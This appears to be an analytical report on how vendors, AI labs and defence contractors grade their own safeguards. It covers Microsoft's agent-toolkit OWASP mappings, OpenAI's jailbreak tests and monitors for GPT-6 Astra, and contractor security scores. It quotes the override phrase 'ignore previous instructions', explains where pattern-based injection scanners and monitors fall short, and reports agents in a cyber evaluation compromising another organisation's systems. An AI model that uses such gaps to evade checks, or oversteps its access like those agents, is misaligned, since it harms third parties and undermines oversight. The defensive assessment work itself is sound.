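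Microsoft's April 2026 announcement, *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit*, gives the toolkit its boldest rating, calling it "the first toolkit to address all 10 OWASP agentic AI risks". A mapping from March, Microsoft's *OWASP Agentic Top 10*, marks all ten "Covered". A later mapping, Microsoft's *OWASP Agentic Security Initiative (ASI 2026)*, claims less, and Microsoft's *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications* (2026) claims much less. Two others concern the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting agents to tools. Microsoft's *OWASP MCP Top 10* uses a draft OWASP list, and Microsoft's *NSA MCP Alignment* (2026) uses guidance from the US National Security Agency.

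| List | Date of rating | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP agentic, 10 risks | March 2026 | 10 covered |
| OWASP agentic, 10 risks (announcement) | April 2026 | "address all 10" |
| OWASP agentic, 11 risks | Undated | 8 full, 3 partial |
| OWASP LLM, 10 risks | April 2026 | 0 full, 9 partial, 1 out of scope |
| OWASP MCP draft, 10 risks | April 2026 | 7 covered, 3 partial |
| NSA guidance, 11 themes | May 2026 | 8 covered, 3 partial |

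Microsoft describes these mappings as internal self-assessments in their index, *Compliance*, and asks readers to report any control that doesn't match its description. It names the 8-of-11 mapping as the authoritative one for agents. That mapping now opens with a disclaimer, missing from the first version, that it is not a third-party audit. But the ten-out-of-ten page is still online, and the project's one-line summary, as copied in Gitpedia's *Agent governance toolkit*, also advertises "10/10".

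### Different lists and versions

The ratings differ partly because the lists cover different risks. Microsoft puts only model theft out of scope, and the agentic list has no counterpart to it. The toolkit only passes requests to models that run elsewhere, so it can't guard the models themselves, and a buyer shouldn't count that against it.

In the later agentic mapping, Microsoft counts eleven entries, but OWASP's agentic list has only ten. The extra one, "agent untraceability", is rated "Full" because the toolkit keeps tamper-evident logs. Without that entry, the score is 7 of 10.

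The LLM mapping's header names the 2025 edition of its list, but its entries follow the 2023 edition, as a note on the page explains. "LLM06" therefore means disclosure of sensitive information on this page, a third meaning in addition to the two described earlier.

The mapping also describes version 1.1.0 of the toolkit. PyPI's *recent updates for agent-governance-toolkit-integrations* (2026) dates version 4.0.0 of the adapters, which connect the toolkit to particular agent frameworks, to 29 May 2026. Some of the gaps have probably closed since the mapping. For example, Microsoft found that the toolkit's log stored the details of every tool call word for word, including any passwords, so the log itself could leak secrets. The MCP mapping describes a component that removes credentials before anything reaches the log. The documentation site doesn't show when this changed, because Microsoft's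 *Changelog* there contains only the words "Documentation coming soon". The release notes are on GitHub.

The MCP mapping gives different coverage figures because they differ in scope. According to the headline, the toolkit fully covers 7 of 10 risks, but a second table on the same page rates the packages for each programming language separately. The .NET packages have strong coverage of six risks, the Rust packages of five, and the Python, TypeScript and Go packages of four each. Microsoft explains that the second table is deliberately narrower, because the headline also counts proxies and services outside the packages. The headline and the table can both be right, but a team that installs only the Python packages would get strong coverage of only four risks.

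### What counts as coverage

The scale probably accounts for more of the spread than the lists or the versions do. For the LLM mapping, Microsoft scanned the code twice, cited the lines behind each claimed mitigation and then looked for ways around it. It found detectors for nine of the ten risks, but it had not connected the detectors for six risks to anything that blocks. No adapter called the prompt-injection scanner. A budget tracker warned when an agent used too many tokens (the units of text that models process) but didn't stop the agent. Another check was supposed to halt actions when the model's confidence fell below 0.8, but no framework supplied a confidence value, so the check never ran.

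Under the action labels described earlier, a scanner that nothing calls doesn't even qualify for "detect". The main exception was the adapter for Microsoft's own Agent Framework, which could stop a rogue agent automatically.

In its defence, Microsoft says it deliberately separated detection from blocking so that operators decide what to enforce. It recommends that the toolkit offer the connections as an option. That is a reasonable design for a software library, but in the announcement Microsoft tells customers that it built governance into the path of every action because "optional security tends to go unadopted".

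The March agentic mapping used a weaker standard, "capability presence", which Microsoft uses to mean that the toolkit contains something relevant to the risk. Microsoft expects that testing this mapping as strictly as the LLM one "would likely surface comparable detection-without-enforcement gaps". By that estimate, some of the ten "Covered" labels would fail the stricter test. The later agentic mapping lists source files for each risk but reports no attempts to bypass the controls, so the same caution applies to its eight "Full" labels.

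The NSA mapping is the only one of the five to include criteria for its labels. A theme is "Covered" if the toolkit contains "production-oriented code and documentation that materially addresses the theme". It is "Partial" if the project's own documents record material limitations or planned improvements. Microsoft applied these criteria to documents and code, without examining a running system. A control with documented limitations can therefore get a lower grade than a worse control whose limitations nobody wrote down.

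### Ratings that contradict each other

The table compares five risks across three of the mappings, with the reason behind each rating. Where the LLM list has no identical entry, the last column uses the nearest one.

| Risk | March agentic mapping | Later agentic mapping | LLM mapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injected instructions | Covered: rules check every action | Full: text patterns | Partial: text patterns |
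| Code execution | Covered: execution rings | Full: review of source code | Partial: checks only Python code |
| Supply chain | Covered: inventory of models, data and software | Partial: no software inventory | Partial: has an inventory, but a scanner only reports |
| Misplaced human trust | Covered: approval workflows | Partial: no approval workflows | Partial: no fact-checking |
| Rogue agents | Covered: kill switch | Full: monitoring and quarantine | Partial: only a person can trigger the kill switch |

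The first row contains the clearest contradiction. In the later agentic mapping, the toolkit gets "Full" for goal hijack because it refuses incoming messages that match a list of text patterns. In the LLM mapping, it gets "Partial" for prompt injection because its scanner relies on text patterns. The scanner catches familiar English phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" and can decode some disguised text, but it misses paraphrases and other languages.

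The difference between the lists can't explain this. Microsoft points out that prompt injection is one way of hijacking an agent's goal, so a toolkit that covered every kind of goal hijack would also cover prompt injection. The version can't explain it either, because the later mapping describes nothing in the toolkit better than pattern matching. The MCP mapping rates a similar risk "Partial" and gives pattern matching as the reason.

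Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* states that the toolkit does not detect indirect prompt injection that corrupts an agent's reasoning. Yet the March mapping includes indirect prompt injection in its description of goal hijack, a risk it marks "Covered". The toolkit can catch some indirect attacks, though, because the MCP mapping includes a scanner that looks for known phrases in what tools return. The announcement credits the toolkit's protection to a "semantic intent classifier", which would judge a message by its meaning. But the LLM mapping reports finding no semantic detection, and the MCP mapping lists a classifier for MCP traffic as future work.

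The March mapping contains a better argument for a high rating than the later one does. Even if an attacker hijacks the agent, the toolkit can refuse the actions the attacker wants. This is its main function, and it doesn't depend on recognising the attack. But the toolkit checks one action at a time. In an example from Microsoft, an agent has permission to read a database and to post on Slack, a workplace chat service, so it could post the customer list to a public channel without breaking any rule. The hypothetical email assistant from earlier could leak the contract in the same way. A rule requiring approval before any email is sent, like the one in the toolkit's sample policy, would give a person the chance to stop the leak.

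Code execution also gets "Full" on thin evidence. The only file Microsoft cites for it is a tool that reviews source code. It flags programs that load pickle files, a Python format for saved data, without verifying where the data came from. Loading a malicious pickle file can run an attacker's code. The entry also mentions rules against two Python functions that run text as code. Such a review may catch a developer's mistake, but it won't stop an agent from writing and running a harmful script.

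In March and April, Microsoft had credited this protection to execution rings, which are privilege levels modelled on those in computer processors. According to an unofficial copy of Microsoft's *Releases*, the notes for version 3.6.0, dated 12 May 2026, describe the rings as "previously stubs" that "now enforce real isolation boundaries". A stub is a placeholder for unwritten code. If the notes are accurate, both the mapping and the announcement relied on a control that did not yet isolate anything. The LLM mapping cites working code for parts of the ring system, so "stubs" may be too harsh, but the rating was still premature.

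The "Full" rating for identity and privilege abuse may be the weakest of all. The detailed entry describes only removing personal data from messages, although the summary table also mentions role-based access rules. Removing that data does not stop an agent that has borrowed an administrator's access token. The March mapping at least cited cryptographic identities and limited permissions.

Some of the errors count against the toolkit. The later mapping marks it down for being unable to produce a software bill of materials (an inventory of a program's components) and for having no workflow for human approval, but the LLM mapping cites code for both. The later mapping also finds no integrity checks on an agent's memory. The LLM mapping describes a guard that performs them, although Microsoft hadn't connected it to the adapters. A buyer therefore can't correct the score by taking a few points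 off. Different people may have written the pages from different parts of the code.

### Two entries rewritten

A more useful entry for goal hijack might read:

"The toolkit partially addresses agent goal hijack (ASI01 in the December 2025 edition of the OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications). With the middleware connected and a policy loaded, it blocks incoming messages that match the policy's text patterns, but it does not recognise the same instruction in other words. It catches instructions hidden in tool outputs only if they use known phrases and the MCP response scanner is running. If an attacker hijacks the agent, the toolkit blocks any single action that the policy forbids, but not a harmful series of permitted actions. The customer must maintain the policy. This rating is based on Microsoft's documentation, which does not state a block rate."

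The condition about the policy is necessary because, as Microsoft warns, the toolkit allows everything if the customer loads no policies. A developer could install it, see "governed" on the dashboard and have no rules in force. The starter policies in Microsoft's *OWASP ASI Policy Mapping* avoid this by refusing every action that they don't expressly permit. They also contain rules against running code, which support a better entry for that risk than the review of source code does:

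The toolkit is rated as partially addressing ASI05 (unexpected code execution), a risk in the December 2025 edition of the OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications. With a starter policy loaded, the toolkit blocks tool calls that would execute code. From version 3.6.0, execution rings are meant to contain an agent that runs code anyway. A separate reviewer warns developers about some unsafe Python before release. The toolkit shares a process with the agent, so the customer must run each agent in its own container. The rating is based on Microsoft's documentation and release notes, which don't state a block rate.

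The reviewer gets no action label in this version because it finds weaknesses, not attacks. The sentence about the shared process is included because an agent that can run arbitrary code might interfere with the software meant to restrain it. The project's introduction, in Gitpedia's copy, recommends separate containers for this reason. It also claims that actions the toolkit denies are "structurally impossible". That is too strong, because the version 4.0.0 notes in Microsoft's release history list fixes for several ways around the toolkit's authorisation checks, so some forbidden actions had been possible until then.

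Strength is blank in both entries because none of the mappings gives a block rate. Microsoft's *Securing MCP* reports a test with 60 prompts, 45 of them adversarial. When the only safeguard was an instruction to the model to follow the rules, the violation rate was 26.67%. This is a good argument for having a control outside the model, but it only measures the violation rate without the toolkit. Microsoft could supply most of the missing strength figure by publishing the violation rate for the same prompts with the toolkit on, along with the number of valid prompts it wrongly refused.

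On the evidence ladder from *AgentStripes*, both entries are E1 (documentation). They could rise to E2 with little work because the code is public and Microsoft names the relevant files, so a buyer's programmer could check them in an afternoon. Few commercial products can be checked this way. Rubinlake's consultancy review, *Agent Governance Toolkit*, notes that the claims about OWASP coverage come without evidence from production use, which reading the code wouldn't supply.

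Microsoft's *Governing MCP tool calls in .NET with the Agent Governance Toolkit* words its claim more carefully, saying that the MCP part of the toolkit "can help address commonly discussed MCP security risks". This claim is much weaker than "address all 10", and the evidence supports it.

### Other vendors' tables

A few other mappings fill in the same kind of table in different ways. These examples aren't a representative sample, so they can't show how common each practice is.

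Bernstein's *OWASP ASI01-10 detector pack* describes a check for goal hijack that, much like Microsoft's, scans for phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". Bernstein labels the check "heuristic", meaning a rule of thumb, where Microsoft uses "Full". Other entries are labelled "delegating", apparently because the decision depends on another component. Neither word gives a success rate, but a buyer who reads "heuristic" will at least expect the check to miss some attacks.

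rul1an's *C1 Mapping* grades the proof instead of the protection. Each rule gets the highest level that its evidence can currently support. "Presence" means there is evidence that a type of event exists in the records, and "field presence" means that specific details exist for at least one such event. The mapping also requires a test before anyone may declare that a signal is missing, and doesn't accept a search of the code as proof. A similar requirement might have caught the inventory and the approval workflow that Microsoft's later mapping overlooked.

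HOL's *OWASP MCP Top 10* has the most useful format for a buyer because it states both what its product, Guard, does and what it doesn't do. For command injection, Guard intercepts risky commands on the local machine but is "not a sandbox for every interpreter the model might use". HOL also warns that Guard is "not a complete prompt-injection preventer", since instructions hidden in retrieved text can steer the model before Guard has any action to check. A buyer can then look for other products to cover these gaps.

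Cequence (2026), which sells a gateway between agents and their tools, takes the opposite approach. It says that its Prompt Guard "blocks injected instructions inline before they reach the model", and that every item on the OWASP list maps to something enforceable. Palo Alto Networks similarly claims to provide mitigation across all ten risks. Both products may be good, but Cequence also mentions that customers can tune the rules as new injection patterns emerge, so its gateway presumably misses some new attacks until someone updates the rules. Adding "known" before "injected instructions" would make the claim easier to defend.

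## How AI labs claim that their safeguards are sufficient

Frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models, publish policies describing the dangers they watch for. When they release a model, they describe the remaining risk as "sufficiently minimized", "acceptable" or "very low". They seldom go through a list of threats and mark each one as addressed.

There is no agreed list of severe AI dangers and the safeguards that go with them. For *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*, Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues (2025) collected 831 safeguards from 13 widely discussed documents. Seven of the documents explicitly linked safeguards to risks, two only implied the links, and four made none. Even common terms varied in meaning. For example, "red teaming", which roughly means attacking a system to find its weaknesses, referred to different methods carried out by different people.

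### What each lab grades

OpenAI uses its *Preparedness Framework*, last rewritten in April 2025, to grade how dangerous a model is. It assigns the main grades, High and Critical, separately for biology and chemistry, for cybersecurity, and for AI self-improvement. A model is High in biology if it could give novices meaningful help in creating a known severe threat. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help.

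OpenAI does not grade the safeguards themselves. Its policy is not to deploy a model rated High until the associated risks are "sufficiently minimized", and for one rated Critical the policy also applies during development. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, recommends what safeguards a model needs, and the company's leadership decides whether those safeguards are enough.

OpenAI said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that the new version had stronger requirements for what "sufficiently minimize" means in practice. But AI Lab Watch, a website that tracks the labs' safety work, calls the standard for High models "super vague" in its review, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, and says it is very unclear how much assurance would be enough.

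The same rewrite changed how a model's risk grade affects its release. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI had previously said it would not release any model above "medium" risk. It now allows the release of high-risk models with appropriate safeguards, and would consider releasing a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI was still applying the framework in autumn 2026, although its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) had said that the company needed a broader approach.

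Anthropic started with grades for safeguards and moved away from them. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first Responsible Scaling Policy paired levels of capability with sets of required protections called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Anthropic promised to pause if it couldn't put the protections in place before a model reached the next level. It substantially rewrote the policy in version 3.0, from February 2026. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, consists mainly of recommendations for the whole industry, a roadmap of safety goals and regular Risk Reports. The ASLs are now in an appendix.

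A Risk Report grades the risk that remains with safeguards in place. In the first one under its new policy, Anthropic set out to evaluate how much catastrophic risk its systems pose, given what they can do and the measures that restrain them. In an October 2025 report on whether its models might sabotage human work, Anthropic called the risk "very low, but not completely negligible". The company makes these judgements itself, but it says that since April 2026 its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects some of the board, has been able to request an outside review and approve the reviewers.

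The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines critical capability levels, at which a model could cause severe harm without extra protection. When a model reaches one of these levels, the developers write a safety case, a structured argument that the safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level. An internal governance body then decides whether the argument is adequate.

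| Lab | What it grades | Typical verdict | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The model's danger (High or Critical) | Risks "sufficiently minimized" | OpenAI's leadership, advised by an internal group |
| Anthropic | The risk that remains with safeguards in place | Risk "very low" | Anthropic, sometimes with an outside review |
| Google DeepMind | The model's danger (critical capability levels) | Safety case adequate, risk acceptable | An internal governance body |

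The grades are easy to misread because OpenAI's "High" is a warning about the model, while a high ASL means strong protection. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that OpenAI's newest flagship is rated High for self-improvement, Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry. None of those three grades measures how well the safeguards work.

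### From a refusal rate to a verdict

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and rated it Critical for cybersecurity, the first model to get that rating. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, has enough detail to follow how OpenAI tested one safeguard, refusal training, and what it concluded. Refusal training teaches the model to turn down harmful hacking requests even when a user disguises them. A disguise that works is called a jailbreak.

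OpenAI wants to stop people from using Astra to exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems, or to carry out an entire attack on such a system. Its worst scenarios include a self-spreading attack on widely used software and an intrusion into the international financial system that costs billions of dollars.

OpenAI measured refusals with a fixed set of disguised requests written by automated attackers. Half came from an attacker not used in Astra's training, which tests whether the model's refusals generalize beyond the attacker it was trained against. Astra refused 91.5% of the cyber requests, with a 95% confidence interval of 88.4% to 94.4%. The width of that interval implies a few hundred cyber requests.

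About one disguised request in 12 therefore succeeded. If an attacker's attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would pass 50% on the eighth attempt. A real attacker would also face classifiers and monitors, which OpenAI switched off for this test to measure the model alone. But the automated attackers had designed their requests to beat older models, and someone who designs requests against Astra will probably get more of them past the model.

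The choice of requests also makes Astra's improvement over earlier models look larger. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before the release, compares Astra's 91.5% with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The system card explains that older models are expected to score low because the requests were meant to defeat them. OpenAI left that explanation out of the announcement.

The next tests were attacks on the model with its other safeguards switched on. OpenAI judged many of them by whether they produced working exploits on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. This is a sensible measure because Astra scores 100% on ExploitBench with the access that OpenAI gives to vetted defenders, so a jailbreak that produces no exploit has failed to unlock something the model can do. The measure is still a proxy, because Astra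 received its grade for a danger that involves flaws nobody has found yet.

Neither previously reported jailbreaks nor systematic variations on them produced qualifying exploits. Searches for new methods found jailbreaks that got the model to help with exploits. OpenAI added protections against these and says it is still testing them. Four private red-teaming organisations could see which stage of the safeguards had blocked each attempt. They found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which required a jailbreak to unlock forbidden help while leaving the model able to do the work.

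OpenAI concluded that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm for release". It relied on judgement to reach this conclusion from the results. In its public account, OpenAI doesn't say what refusal rate would have been too low or how many new jailbreaks would have postponed the launch. The reasoning is in an internal Safeguards Report, which the Safety Advisory Group and the leadership used and which contains details that could help attackers. OpenAI announced its conclusion on 1 September, when it says it was still running a new wave of red-teaming.

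The evidence is much better than most of what security vendors publish, and the verdict may well be right. But a reader who sees only the verdict can't tell how close the decision was. For this safeguard, OpenAI could have written: "Without our other safeguards, Astra refuses 91.5% of disguised cyber requests in a fixed set written to defeat earlier GPT models. We expect a lower rate against attackers who design requests for Astra. We ran this test ourselves."

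The scope should also include who the user is. Vetted defenders can use a looser setting called Daybreak Blue, which raises the share of proof-of-concept exploit tasks that Astra completes from 2.4% to 92%. An attacker who took over a defender's account would get far more help than an ordinary user, although monitoring would continue. OpenAI includes compromised accounts in its threat model and requires individual members to turn on extra account security.

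Elsewhere in the same document, OpenAI is precise about the scope of a monitor that watches for Astra acting beyond the user's instructions. The monitor does not run in one of OpenAI's programming interfaces, where the model can't reason and use tools at the same time. For some requests in another interface, it can send an alert but cannot pause the conversation. These details tell customers when to expect only an alert and when to expect a stronger response. OpenAI adds that harm can occur before the monitor intervenes.

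### One verdict for very different safeguards

OpenAI had reached almost the same verdict two months earlier, when its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) said that it had adapted its safeguards to each model to "sufficiently minimize the associated risks". GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra have the same danger grade in biology, High, but their measured safeguards differ.

| Biology tests | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
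|---|---|---|
| Disguised high-risk requests refused, model alone | 5.8% | 97.3% |
| Harmful requests refused, safeguards on | 66.2% | 82.9% |
| Harmless requests allowed, safeguards on | 99% | 95.3% |

The first row comes from OpenAI's own test and exaggerates the difference, for the reason given above. The other two come from SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, and include milder refusals in which the model answers without giving real help. The safeguards still brought a substantial improvement, but they also turned away more harmless requests.

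These figures don't show that the July verdict was wrong. OpenAI argues that one harmful answer matters less in biology than it might seem, because an attacker would need repeated, tailored help over many steps, and the company can notice and ban the user along the way. This argument is a good reason not to treat a refusal rate as the probability of a disaster, but it is weaker against a jailbreak that works on many requests, since the attacker could use it at every step. Readers could not tell from the phrase "sufficiently minimized" that the model's own resistance to jailbreaks had changed so much between July and September.

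A verdict on the whole system can also hide the failure of one part. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of OpenAI's next flagship model before its release in November. An early variant rarely refused requests for help with evading biological screening when its separate biological classifiers were switched off, while the variants with full production safeguards refused throughout. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request.

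The claim "the product refuses these requests" was true both before and after the repair. But before the repair, the classifiers provided nearly all the protection on that task, and an attacker who got past them would have met little resistance from the model. SecureBio found this because it could test the layers separately. It had 18 days from first access to final report. On the scale of AI Assurance Levels described earlier, that time was closer to the lowest level than SecureBio's access was.

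### Stating the requirement before the result

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published guidance in February 2025 on evaluating safeguards against misuse. It asks a developer to work in this order:

1. State what the safeguards must achieve, including which harms and which attackers they are for.
2. Describe the safeguards and how they are supposed to meet those requirements.
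3. Collect evidence on whether they do.
4. Plan how to check them again after release, when new jailbreaks will appear.
5. Explain why the evidence and the plan together are enough.

The order matters because a company that has already seen its results can easily decide that they are sufficient. Astra's system card covers the middle three steps in some detail. For the first step, it describes attackers and scenarios but sets no measurable standard, and most of the fifth step is in the internal report. The institute's guidance doesn't set a pass mark either, so a developer could follow all five steps with a very undemanding requirement, though that requirement would at least be visible.

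A 2024 report by RAND, an American research organisation, uses five levels to grade a lab's security against the theft of model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without any of the lab's filters. Each level corresponds to the kind of attacker that the lab could probably keep out.

| Level | Attacker the protection should withstand |
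|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Leading state-level hacking organisations in their standard operations |
| SL5 | The most capable of those organisations, when the theft is a top priority |

A lab that claims "SL3" expects to stop a criminal gang but not a determined state, while a claim of "robust security controls" doesn't specify which attackers the lab expects to stop. AI Lab Watch complained that nobody could work out a security level from the principles listed in OpenAI's framework. Google DeepMind, by contrast, uses RAND's levels to recommend how strongly to protect a model at each critical capability level.

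No lab can stage a top-priority operation by a major state to test its defenses, so a claim of SL5 would have to rest largely on analysis. The levels also cover only theft of model weights, so a lab could fully protect its weights while its model answered every harmful question from customers.

Labs could specify which attackers their misuse safeguards should withstand, as security levels such as SL5 do. A lab might say that its filters should withstand a novice with a weekend and a list of published jailbreaks, or an expert team with a month and its own automated attacks. Testers can recruit both kinds of attacker, so such a claim is easier to check than a claim to meet SL5.

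### Outside ratings of the labs

Several outside groups rate the labs. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published policies of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria. The criteria fall into four groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the whole process. Scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%.

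They also calculated that a company adopting the best practice among the 12 on each criterion would score 54%, so the low marks don't come only from asking for things that no lab has done. The gap between this best-practice score and the median was widest in governance, at 75% against 20%, perhaps because companies can copy governance practices from older industries. Seven of the 12 scored zero for involving internal auditors.

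One part of the rubric covers what the Astra verdict lacked. A policy should pair every danger threshold with a safeguard threshold, which is the measurable level of protection required once a model reaches that level of capability. The company should base both thresholds on a stated risk tolerance, meaning the likelihood and severity of harm it will accept. All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining such a tolerance. Their thresholds often depend on words like "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable condition.

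Stelling and colleagues base their percentages on whether a policy contains a commitment, and they warn that they don't assess its quality or whether the company keeps it. A lab with leaky filters would therefore score well if its policy were thorough. The standard comes from a risk management framework by Campos and others, and Campos is also an author of the evaluation, so the scoring isn't independent of the standard. The evaluation includes a reason for each of its 780 scores, which lets a company dispute any of them. Anthropic's score of 34% predates version 3.0 of its policy.

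The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, publishes an AI Safety Index in which a panel of experts gives companies letter grades. Stelling and colleagues describe the index as having 33 indicators in six domains, and as broader and less detailed than their own work. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI got the best overall grade, a C+, and Google DeepMind got a C. No company got better than a D for its plans to keep control of AI that surpasses humans.

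The index uses some test results from models, but most of its indicators concern policies, disclosure and governance. A C+ therefore reflects how a company is run more than how often its filters stop attacks. How a company is run still matters, because a badly run company may later weaken a good filter. But neither rating is evidence that a particular safeguard works.

### Judgement or fixed grades

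The labs have a serious argument for relying on judgement. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says the company wants structured safety documents before any major training run continues. But OpenAI doubts that safety cases for AI can be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that nobody has seen before. A number fixed in advance might measure the wrong thing by the time a model reaches it. Stelling and colleagues partly agree, writing that discretion may be pragmatic while the technology is so uncertain and that low scores may be natural in a young field.

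Karnofsky, who helped to devise the idea of responsible scaling policies and now works at Anthropic, defends the looser version 3.0 on other grounds. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he writes that one aim of the original idea was to make companies work urgently on safeguards. A company that has said a model is unsafe without certain protections will try hard to have them ready. He argues that the commitment can have this effect without being "ironclad", as long as falling short would be embarrassing.

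Critics reply that people had treated the commitment as firm. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises many people had based important decisions on, and that the new policy's fundamental design principle is flexibility. A commenter on Karnofsky's essay recalls Anthropic employees saying in almost every conversation that the policy was an explicit commitment and that outsiders should hold the company to it.

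The risk of embarrassment can hold a lab to its promises only if outsiders can see the standard it promised to meet. If a lab promises only to minimise the risk "sufficiently", the lab itself decides whether it has kept that promise. Under several of the policies that Stelling and colleagues read, labs measure risk relative to competitors, so standards could fall across the industry without any company breaking its word.

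Still, a lab's judgement of its own safeguards can slow its research. In August 2026, before it had confirmed Astra's Critical grade, OpenAI reported that it had paused some training for two weeks and was holding back its largest planned run for longer while it tested its safeguards. Many other Astra workloads stayed paused until they met stricter security requirements, which the company said brought great cost and delays to its research. OpenAI had in effect judged its own safeguards insufficient, although it began the two-week pause in response to an incident in which agents running a cyber evaluation compromised another organisation's systems.

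Judgement can restrain a lab, but the lab still needs a stated standard, because the same people who decide that the safeguards are too weak will later decide when they have become strong enough, and sales depend on that decision. At the start of a pause, a lab could publish the test it will use and the result it is waiting for, and still keep its discretion. If it then released the model with a worse result, it would have to explain why.

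## Comparing self-ratings with independent assessments

A company may grade its own safeguards too highly, but it is hard to tell by how much until someone else grades them. Some of the best-documented comparisons are of US defence contractors, which must rate themselves on a published numerical scale.

The scale comes from SP 800-171, a standard from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It lists 110 requirements, such as two-factor login and staff training, for protecting sensitive but unclassified government information. *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*, from the American think tank CSIS, explains that contractors holding such information have had to follow NIST's standards since 2017, and that for eight years the government largely relied on contractors to report their own compliance.

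### How the score works

A contractor starts with 110 points and loses one, three or five for each requirement it doesn't meet, under the rules in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations. A contractor that met none would score -203, so a score of zero means losing just over a third of the 313 points that can be lost.

Partly meeting a requirement usually earns no credit. The Defense Department's assessors, DIBCAC (2020), describe the method as "not designed to credit partial implementation (with minor exceptions)". A contractor can therefore easily overstate its score without lying. Suppose it has put ten five-point requirements in place on most of its computers but not all. If it gives itself half credit, it loses 25 points and files a score of 85. Under the actual rule, it loses 50 points and should have filed 60.

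The Department of Defense's *NIST SP 800-171 DoD Assessment Methodology* (2020) also grades the evidence behind each score. A contractor's self-assessment gets only "low" confidence, a government review of the documents gets "medium", and "high" requires assessors to watch the controls at work. Most coverage claims don't separate strength from evidence in this way. The separation helps only if the two grades are reported together, because a buyer who hears "104" without "low confidence" may take it for a test result.

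### A filed 104 and an assessed -142

MORSECORP, a contractor in Massachusetts, filed a score of 104 in January 2021. In July 2022 a cybersecurity consultant told the company that its score was -142. According to the Department of Justice's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*, the company didn't correct the filed score until June 2023, three months after the government subpoenaed it. It settled in March 2025 under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover money from companies that knowingly submit false claims for payment.

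The two scores differ by 246 points out of a possible 313. A contractor with a score of 104 has left between two and six requirements unmet. Foley & Lardner's *Latest FCA Cybersecurity Settlement Shows Enforcement Remains a Priority Under Trump Administration* reports that the outside audit found 78% of the required measures missing, which would be about 86 of the 110.

The company is unlikely to have dismantled some 80 measures in the eighteen months between the two scores, though its security could have worsened. MORSECORP also admitted that it had not fully implemented all the requirements at any point from January 2018 to February 2023. The rule on partial credit could explain more of the gap. If many of the 86 measures were partly finished, a company that counted them as done could have reached 104 without inventing anything. The Justice Department's announcement doesn't give the number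 of partly finished measures.

In its published admissions, the company acknowledges leaving its score of 104 in place for eleven months after the consultant's finding, but not having known in January 2021 that the score was wrong. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *For Better or MORSE* (2025), calls the company's settlement the first under the Act based on a defence contractor's failure to promptly update its score after a lower outside result. Whatever caused the original error, the company had no good reason to keep reporting 104 once it had the consultant's figure.

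### A filed 98 for a system that may not have existed

In the Georgia Tech case, the university and its research corporation filed a score of 98 for the whole campus in December 2020. The government alleged that Georgia Tech had no campus-wide IT system, and that the score described a "fictitious" or "virtual" environment rather than any system that would handle the protected information. It also alleged that a laboratory doing sensitive cyber-defence research ran no antivirus software on its computers and networks until December 2021.

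The research corporation agreed to pay $875,000. The Department of Justice's *Georgia Tech Research Corporation Agrees to Pay $875,000* states that the claims are allegations only and that there has been no finding of liability. It also gives no second score, so we can't tell from this case how many points too high the 98 was. If the allegations are right, that difference would mean little, because even a correctly calculated score for the wrong system gives the buyer no information about the right one.

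Both cases began with lawsuits by whistleblowers, who received $851,000 from the MORSECORP settlement and $201,250 from Georgia Tech's. The two Georgia Tech whistleblowers had worked on the university's cybersecurity team. Cases reach the Justice Department this way only if someone knows about the problem, is willing to sue, and the problem seems serious enough to pursue. These two cases therefore show that a filed score can be badly wrong, but not how often this happens.

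### What is known about other contractors

The Defense Department does not appear to have published filed and assessed scores side by side for a representative group of contractors, though it presumably has both for many that its assessors have visited. The closest official figure in CSIS's account comes from the department's inspector general, who reviewed ten research contractors in 2022 and found all ten in violation of NIST's standards. The sample is small, and a contractor counts as in violation whether it misses one of the 110 requirements or 86.

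A yearly survey commissioned by CyberSheath, which sells compliance services to contractors, gives broader but weaker evidence. The table combines figures from MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, and Infosecurity Magazine's *US Defense Contractors Admit Their Rising CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate*.

| Year | Average self-reported score | Extremely or very confident that the score is accurate |
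|---|---|---|
| 2022 | -25 | not given |
| 2023 | -15 | not given |
| 2024 | -12 | 94% |
| 2025 | +33 | 89% |
| 2026 | +51 | 65% |

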